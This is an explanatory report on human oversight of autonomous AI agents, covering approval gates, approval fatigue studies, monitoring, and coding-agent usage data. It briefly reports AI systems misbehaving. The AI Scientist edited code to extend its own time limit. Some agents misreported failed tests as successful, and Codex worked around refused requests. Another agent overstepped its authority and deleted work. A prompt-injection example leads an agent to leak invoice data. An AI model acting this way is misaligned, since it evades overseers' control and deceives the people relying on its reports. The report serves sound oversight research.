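# Human oversight and continuous evaluation of highly autonomous AI systems

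## What does it mean to oversee an AI system that acts on its own?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong, so that fewer errors cause harm. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define it in nearly the same way in *Challenges of Human Oversight* and add that it typically happens while the system is running.

For a long time, overseeing an AI system meant checking a single output, such as a credit score or a medical prediction, which a person could accept or reject. AI agents give people more to check because they pursue a goal through several steps, using tools that change files, accounts or the physical world. An agent is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can turn a request in ordinary language into a plan. Other software carries out the plan by running commands, opening web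 pages, editing documents or sending messages. Each of these actions is a tool call. The trace records every tool call in a run, its result and any reasoning the model wrote along the way.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to explain how overseeing an AI agent differs from overseeing earlier automation. A driver who follows a navigation app delegates route-finding, but someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates the judgment about how to reach it. The overseer, the person who supervises the agent, therefore has to assess its steps as well as its answer. The overseer is often the user who asked for the work. Oversight also involves the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use.

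### One task, from goal to result

One of the laboratory's test tasks shows the sequence. Researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small LED switched on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. They gave the agent the goal of comparing the flies' speed with the light on and off. The expected plan was to average each fly's speed separately for each condition, then average across the flies. To carry it out, an agent has to open the data, run code and write a results file. This agent produced a tidy file with numbers inside the allowed tolerance, and the scientists at first thought the run had succeeded.

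The agent had skipped the per-fly step. It had picked one fly with a lot of data and used it to represent the whole group, and by luck that fly moved at close to the average speed. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

A person could have stepped in at several points. Before the run, the user could have written the per-fly rule into the instructions or limited which files the agent could touch. Passi and Singh call this steering. The user could also have read the plan before letting the agent start. During the run, an overseer doing real-time monitoring could have watched the code appear and stopped the agent. An audit after the run did catch the error. Checking only the final numbers, the easiest and most common form of review, would have missed it.

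### How long a task agents can complete

The fly analysis is a small job, and agents now take on much bigger ones. The most widely shared measure of how big a job they can handle is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to complete a set of software tasks and times them. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than the human did.

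*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in the year, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure above 16 hours. The best agents therefore seem able to complete, about half the time, software tasks that take an expert two working days or more, though nobody has a firm figure for how much more. In June METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound, though it thought the model was unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

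These tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added far longer and more open-ended work, and models did worse where the task called for judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with the companies' own data on internal work. The extrapolation puts frontier models' time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which makes those estimates roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios are rough because the comparison mixes an extrapolated benchmark with differently measured office work, but their direction agrees with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

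The success rate matters as much to an overseer as the task length. At the 50% horizon, about half the runs fail, and someone has to identify which ones.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussion of oversight focuses on the person's place in the system's "loop" of decision and action. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system cannot act until a person contributes or approves, and the point where it must wait is called an approval gate. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In a looser kind of review, nobody follows individual actions. Someone might instead read a sample of traces every week or track the failure rate, and change the settings if overall performance looks poor.

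Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial metaphor obscures more than it clarifies, and they replace it with a causal question about what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without the person's action, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate", which makes their contribution constitutive. If the output goes ahead by default but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden it, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch", which makes their contribution corrective.

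Older scales of automation place a machine that acts only after a human approves next to one that acts unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. The two can look almost identical on a screen, but if the overseer is away, only the second will act. Baum and Laux treat this as a difference in kind, which a numbered scale presents as just one more step.

An oversight role applies to a particular process, so one person can hold several roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that requires the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

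That last possibility leads to their account of timing, which divides on-the-loop control into three modes:

- Synchronous control can stop an output before it takes effect. The usual picture is a person at a live dashboard, but a batch of decisions that waits overnight for review counts too, because the reviewer can still change them.
- Asynchronous control comes after the output has taken effect, so it can only alter what the system does next.
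- Anticipatory control sets limits on permissible actions before the system runs, and the person revises them in the light of what happens. A limit that nobody can revisit is ordinary design.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of a real case of asynchronous oversight. Eight university tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor reviewed a bad explanation, the student had already read it. The lecturer used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once during the study, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

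Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to correct them one decision at a time, and that limits set in advance may work better. They offer this as a direction for further work and do not test it. Setting limits in advance is also difficult because the person writing them has to foresee what the agent might do.

### Whether routine approval counts as oversight

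Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for people on the loop. Their human overseer is someone who has prepared for the role and can consciously monitor the process and intervene to reduce the risk substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on every request passes the causal test for being in the loop, since nothing happens without the click. But that person exercises no judgment and has become part of the process, which leaves nobody outside it to correct it.

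Common usage is broader. In Langer and colleagues' report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists both monitoring and human approval of outputs as activities that serve the aims of oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply "human in the loop" to any approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace this breadth to the blending of three fields: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training material. Like Baum and Laux, they see little value in routine clicking. They warn of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests for permission.

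This disagreement is partly about words. A reviewer who reads each request and refuses the bad ones clearly lowers the risk, and Baum and Laux can account for this by saying that the reviewer holds both roles. But they see a drawback in combining the roles, because someone whose job is to keep a process moving has less critical distance from it. They suggest having an independent person review the overall pattern, or designing the interface to show where the operator's judgment differs from an outside benchmark.

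Whichever terms are used, an approval button is not evidence that anyone is overseeing the agent. An overseer who never intervened was not necessarily neglectful, and may have watched a long run of sound decisions while ready to stop a bad one.

### Autonomy as a scale of user roles

Agents differ in how often they involve a person, and engineers have long used scales to describe such differences. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea work and to the car industry's levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their five levels on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they illustrate every level with the same request for help understanding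 the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user does the research | Directs the whole workflow |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over any part |
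| Consultant | Leads the work and asks which literature to explore | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen, a missing credential or an action that needs consent | Says yes or no, supplies what is missing |
| Observer | Plans, researches and writes the full report | Reads the activity log, uses an emergency off-switch |

Labels from different scales do not match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, *Defining AI Agents* (2026)

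 sets beside it a scale built on the AI's role, in which a "consultant" is an AI that takes a substantive part only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user, and the agent leads.

Feng and colleagues' main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The table reflects this by keeping the model, the tools and the computer the same in every row. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The level therefore depends on the agent's permissions, its tools and the points at which it has to stop, as well as on the model. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's maximum level, and that the developer renew the certificate whenever the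 tools or the working environment change.

A lower level of autonomy does not guarantee a lower risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a single click of approval to do so pose similar dangers.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Including a person in the workflow achieves little if they cannot use that position to oversee the system. According to Passi and Singh, an overseer needs to know what the system can and cannot do, observe its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time to make a difference. Any one of these four can be missing even when the other three are present.

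Overseeing another of the laboratory's fly tasks required knowing that the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, so an overseer who does not know about this kind of mistake has no reason to look for it.

Observation can fail when there is too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and few users would read the complete log of 7,230 words.

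The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, is an example of a control problem. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The researchers had set the limit in a file that the system could access.

Intervention fails when the overseer acts too late. For example, an agent might delete a folder that has no backup, and the user might find the deletion in the log the next morning. The user can see and understand what happened, and could have forbidden it, but can no longer recover the files.

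In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They studied only a small number of settings, so their evidence cannot establish how common this imbalance is. Langer and colleagues give a somewhat different list of conditions, which adds self-control and fitting intentions to access to information and the power to act. These additions cover a case that the four conditions leave out, in which an overseer could see the problem and stop it but is too tired or unwilling.

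### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Any check on an agent's actions, whether a person or a piece of software performs it, can let a dangerous action through or stop a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, which statisticians call the false-negative rate. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks or flags. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous:

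| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All actions | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false alarm rate is only 49 out of 980, or 5%, but 49 of the 64 blocked actions were harmless, so about three in four alarms are false. This happens whenever dangerous actions are rare, and it tires the person who has to answer the alarms.

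Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a check works. The check in the table gets 946 of the 1,000 actions right, while a check that allowed everything would get 980 right and stop nothing. The chance of a miss also grows over a long task. If an agent attempts three dangerous actions and the check has an independent 25% chance of missing each, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate means much without the other, because a developer can bring the miss rate down to zero by blocking every action, which raises the false alarm rate to 100% and prevents the agent from doing any work.

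## How well does asking a person to approve each action work?

In theory, an approval gate is the strictest form of supervision, because the system can't take a gated action without a person's consent. Its weakness is that the person has to stay attentive while reviewing dozens or hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

### How an approval gate is built

The developer first decides which actions need permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has by default asked before running a command or modifying a file. It needs no approval to use a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that asks only before an irreversible step such as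 a payment.

The rules for when an agent must ask permission can differ within one product. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission setting covered, but its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, accessed Gmail without asking.

An approval request usually shows a short description or the command the agent wants to run. Even an expert may not be able to tell from this what the action will do. For example, *python3 setup.py* looks like routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a prompt that showed a command without its effect on the files.

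To reduce approval requests, most systems let users grant a standing permission, typically by choosing "always" instead of "once". Such permissions can outlast the reason for granting them. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and an old session still had its access when they reopened it. Only six of the 21 research designs they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The names of settings can also mislead. Under the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, a model sometimes approved actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user.

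Refusing a request stops one tool call, but the agent then usually looks for another way to reach the same goal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new route respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse an action and to rule out an approach. For example, a user might refuse to let an agent read a password file, or rule out anything that requires the password.

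### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

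Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but it cannot explain most of the misses, because testers who met the command early still let it through about 83% of the time. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about files that were not their own. The decline itself is also questionable, because Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late or how it chose the moment, and people who reach 50 prompts may work differently from those who do not.

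### What happens in ordinary use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and about 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing every shell command and another 43% had a practically equivalent rule, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those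 who wrote rules. Broad rules would cover nearly half of active users in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. At the testers' average rate, a person would be expected to approve 1.73 of the two dangerous requests. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.136², or about 98%. The expected number approved is 1.66 at the early-session rate and 1.9 at the rate after 50 prompts.

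The same example shows why a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. A perfect approver would refuse two requests and approve 998, a 99.8% approval rate. Someone with a 97% approval rate refuses 30 requests, which could include both dangerous commands or neither. The usage figure is therefore consistent with any miss rate from zero to 100%, and only planted commands like those in the experiment can narrow that range.

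### How far the result can be trusted

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and developers might read more carefully when a mistake could destroy their work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the data cannot distinguish a small group of people who are consistently attentive from a large group who are occasionally attentive.

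Anthropic published the result to justify making its automated reviewer the default instead of human approval, so it had an interest in human approval looking poor. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's response to the announcement, accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not produce safe behaviour. Willison wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's separate claim that the new mode defeats attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

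Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier post, it conceded that switching to the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment measured how people ordinarily respond to approval requests in a long coding session and has little bearing on how well a person would examine a few important requests.

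### Whether independent studies agree

People did considerably better in two independent experiments that also planted bad requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulation went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

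In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of these requests. The last column of the table applies each study's block rate to the example of two dangerous commands in 1,000 requests.

| Study | Bad requests shown to each person | Bad requests blocked | Harmless requests refused | Expected to pass, out of two |
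|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported | 1.73 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.10 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.81 |

In all three studies, people approved a large share of the requests they should have refused, with estimates from about 40% to 86%. The estimates probably differ in part because bad requests appeared more often in some studies than in others. When half the requests are bad, people soon learn to look for them. Yan's participants had also judged sample actions before they started, which may have put them on guard. In both independent studies, people refused more than 3% of the harmless requests, whereas Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests. This may also be a sign that the participants were more on guard, but the tasks and the people differed too. The effect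 of rarity remains a guess until someone runs an experiment that varies how often danger appears, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

What people approve also depends on the kind of harm. The overreach in Yan's study was often mild and could look helpful. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were meant to be unmistakable, so the low block rate there is more striking.

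People also do poorly when they have to notice trouble during a task without being asked a clear yes-or-no question. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong with a compromised agent, and 25% did when an alert interrupted them.

In surveys, many developers report approving some actions without close review. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

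Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% approved actions without properly reading the prompts. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%, against 43% of the others), and the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show why, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

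### Asking less often

If people stop reading because the system asks too often, one possible remedy is to ask less. Yan tested this by having a separate group of 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The number of prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the share of overreach that the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve every action.

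The rules themselves allowed little overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action, and they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. People without rules had approved 40%. Part of this gap is due to selection, since those most opposed to an action could rule it out beforehand and never see the prompt. But selection cannot explain the overall result, because the group blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions even when automatic refusals are counted. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected already, but Yan did not test that explanation.

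Another option is to have the user approve a whole plan before the agent starts. People engage more with plans than with single actions, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This figure shows that people will read and push back when a request concerns something they have a view on, but it does not show that they catch more danger. A user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because a better idea has come up, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans to test whether users would notice them.

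Approving a plan also leaves the work unchecked. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) tended to treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and they judged the result by the quality of the plan. If an agent planned to average each fruit fly's speed separately but skipped that step, as the laboratory's agent did, someone who had read only the plan could still be satisfied with the result.

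*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment with an everyday assistant in which some failures came from the plan and others from its execution. In one task, the plan combined two transactions in a single step, and the agent missed one of them when users could not edit the plan. In another, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that did not match the request. Involving users during execution clearly improved performance only in the travel task, where they could correct the agent's choice. Involving them in planning sometimes made the plan worse.

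The two kinds of approval therefore catch different mistakes, and Magentic-UI combines them by letting users edit the plan and then asking for approval again before irreversible actions. Some errors still get past both. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use the system to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three arrived at the right answer. An estimate made halfway through a task is unlikely to appear in the plan, and it doesn't trigger an approval request because it isn't an irreversible action.

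Many developers want more than one approval at the start but less than constant interruption. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted this only when something risky or unexpected came up. In Wu and colleagues' larger survey, 65% wanted the agent to consult them before it changed code that was critical, in live use or important for security, and 57% wanted it to stop and ask when their instructions were unclear.

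### What the approver needs to see

An approver who sees only the agent's description of an action is relying on the system under review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. The exact command is more reliable than a description, but it can look harmless when the danger comes from earlier steps.

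In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called *report.csv*. The agent then asks for approval to send *report.csv* to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing on the screen shows that the file contains data the user said not to send.

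To find out what helps, they compared four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people using each:

| What the screen shows | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
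| The same facts as in the full log, linked into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version quotes the user's restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Its facts come from a separate record of tool calls, never from the agent's account. The approver can open the events each statement is based on. The approval covers only the exact action on the screen, so changing the recipient would require a new check.

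Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Linking them brought a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration, so the gain may not be real. Linking the facts made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 of these with each of the two fuller screens.

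The fuller screens also take time. At the study's median speeds, reviewing 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours with the short description and more than nine with the linked version. Few people would put up with that, so detailed evidence makes most sense for a small number of consequential requests.

Approvers also need to know whether they can undo an action. Deleting a file that has a backup does much less harm than deleting the only copy, yet the two requests can look identical. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action can be undone and that systems ask for extra confirmation when it can't. For code changes, a comparison of the old and new versions may help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such comparisons were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action, such as destructive commands and access to secrets, without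 close review. This may simply be because careful developers do both.

A better display can also make people overconfident. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned Magentic-UI's record to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Hossain and colleagues similarly warn that an approver who trusts their design's statement of consequences may accept a wrong one. They have not yet tested whether people would catch it.

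## How does a person supervise by watching, interrupting and checking afterwards?

In on-the-loop supervision, the agent acts without waiting for permission, so the overseer has to notice problems without being alerted and intervene before they cause lasting harm. The overseer's work starts before the run and continues after it.

### Supervising a run from start to finish

Before the agent starts, the overseer decides what it may do. Passi and Singh distinguish configuration from guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent can open or how many tool calls it can make. Guidance tells the agent how to work within those boundaries, for example by supplying a partial solution or splitting a large job into small steps. Guidance is less reliable because the agent can misread or ignore it, while a well-built boundary holds even when nobody is watching.

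The computational biology team that Passi and Singh observed argued over how much guidance to give the agent. A minimal prompt contained only the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt, but the run was more expensive. Because the team was testing the agent, its supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt would give away the solution. An ordinary user has a different reason to leave out details, since writing them all takes much of the effort that the agent was meant to save.

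While the agent is running, the overseer can follow the live trace, which typically shows each command, its result and any change of plan, but there is usually too much to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that one prompt leads to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at 240 words a minute.

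A practical overseer therefore looks for a few signs that the work is still on course. In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). The lead researcher first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. He then checked a plot of leg speed with a line marking the cutoff at 20 millimetres per second. The leg counts as planted below that speed and as moving above it. A trained classifier might label the movements equally well, but he could see the cutoff and judge whether it made sense.

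These plots reveal gross errors quickly, but both would still look right after a one-frame shift between Python and MATLAB. The team also examined its agents' work after each run rather than continuously, so the example suggests what a live display could show but does not test whether live watching works.

Software can monitor for chosen signs, such as a command that deletes files, and alert the overseer when one appears, so the overseer doesn't have to watch all the time. This oversight depends on how often the software misses these signs or raises false alarms. Even after an alert, the overseer may overlook the problem, as most of Li and colleagues' participants did.

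If something looks wrong, the overseer can pause the agent, give it new instructions or stop it. Stopping prevents further actions, but a command already sent to another computer may keep running. The overseer can also take over, as in Magentic-UI, where the user can take control of the agent's browser at any moment. Taking over requires knowing what the agent has done so far, which is difficult for someone who has been doing other work. Participants in tests by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but found its record long and repetitive when they did. Several wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, change it and continue from there.

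After the run, the overseer reconstructs what happened, but Passi and Singh found that the necessary information is often scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory. The record can also be wrong. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. An overseer would catch this kind of error by checking the cart, file or account itself, not by reading the log more closely.

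### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often use full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks permission, and also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is cut off.

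Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings start everyone off with approvals. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the beginning. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how often people should have stepped in.

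People seem to have interrupted mostly to steer the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves (7% each). Danger was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

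Agents also stop on their own to consult the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, asked about a vague request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. These stops help an overseer who isn't watching, but only if the agent recognises when it is uncertain. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

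*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by outside researchers, had different results. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The comparison below uses only its Claude Code data.

| | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
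| Longest 0.1% of turns | Over 45 minutes at the January peak | 55 minutes or more |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5%, rising to 9% with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
| Turns in which the agent stops to ask | More than users interrupt | 3.0% to 3.2% |

In the later data, users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask, the opposite of what Anthropic found in its own data. This weakens the case for relying on agents to ask for help, though the two studies may count stops differently, and developers who publish their logs are not typical users.

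Interruptions were also a small part of how these developers supervised the agent. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure once it had finished its turn, so most of their supervision came afterwards. This suits programming, where a developer can usually discard a bad change before it reaches anyone else.

People who push back often can still miss problems. Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing. Yet code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written entirely by people. Baumann and colleagues counted these weaknesses with an automatic scanner, and differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. But a security weakness often has no visible effect when the program runs, so a developer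 who judges the code by whether it works will often miss it.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, about a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Only 9.3% of these episodes ended in a fix visible in the conversation. Of those fixes, 91.5% came after the developer pushed back, 5.5% from the developer taking over, and 3% from the agent correcting itself.

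Tang and colleagues counted a mistake only if a developer objected to it, so the last figure does not mean that agents correct only 3% of their mistakes. The data leave out most errors that an agent quietly fixed, along with errors that nobody noticed. The more useful result for an overseer is that the agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes, for example by declaring a test or an upload successful when it had failed. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although developers objected less often per turn overall.

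Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes (0.07%), most of them after an agent had exceeded its explicit authority. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. They warn against taking this as evidence that the agents are safe, because developers were present and dealt with many of the errors before they could spread. They doubt that agents working in the background will have the same protection.

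### How often a person is involved

Claude Code users sit at a terminal and can see what the agent is doing. To learn about other settings, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents customers had built on its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

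People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

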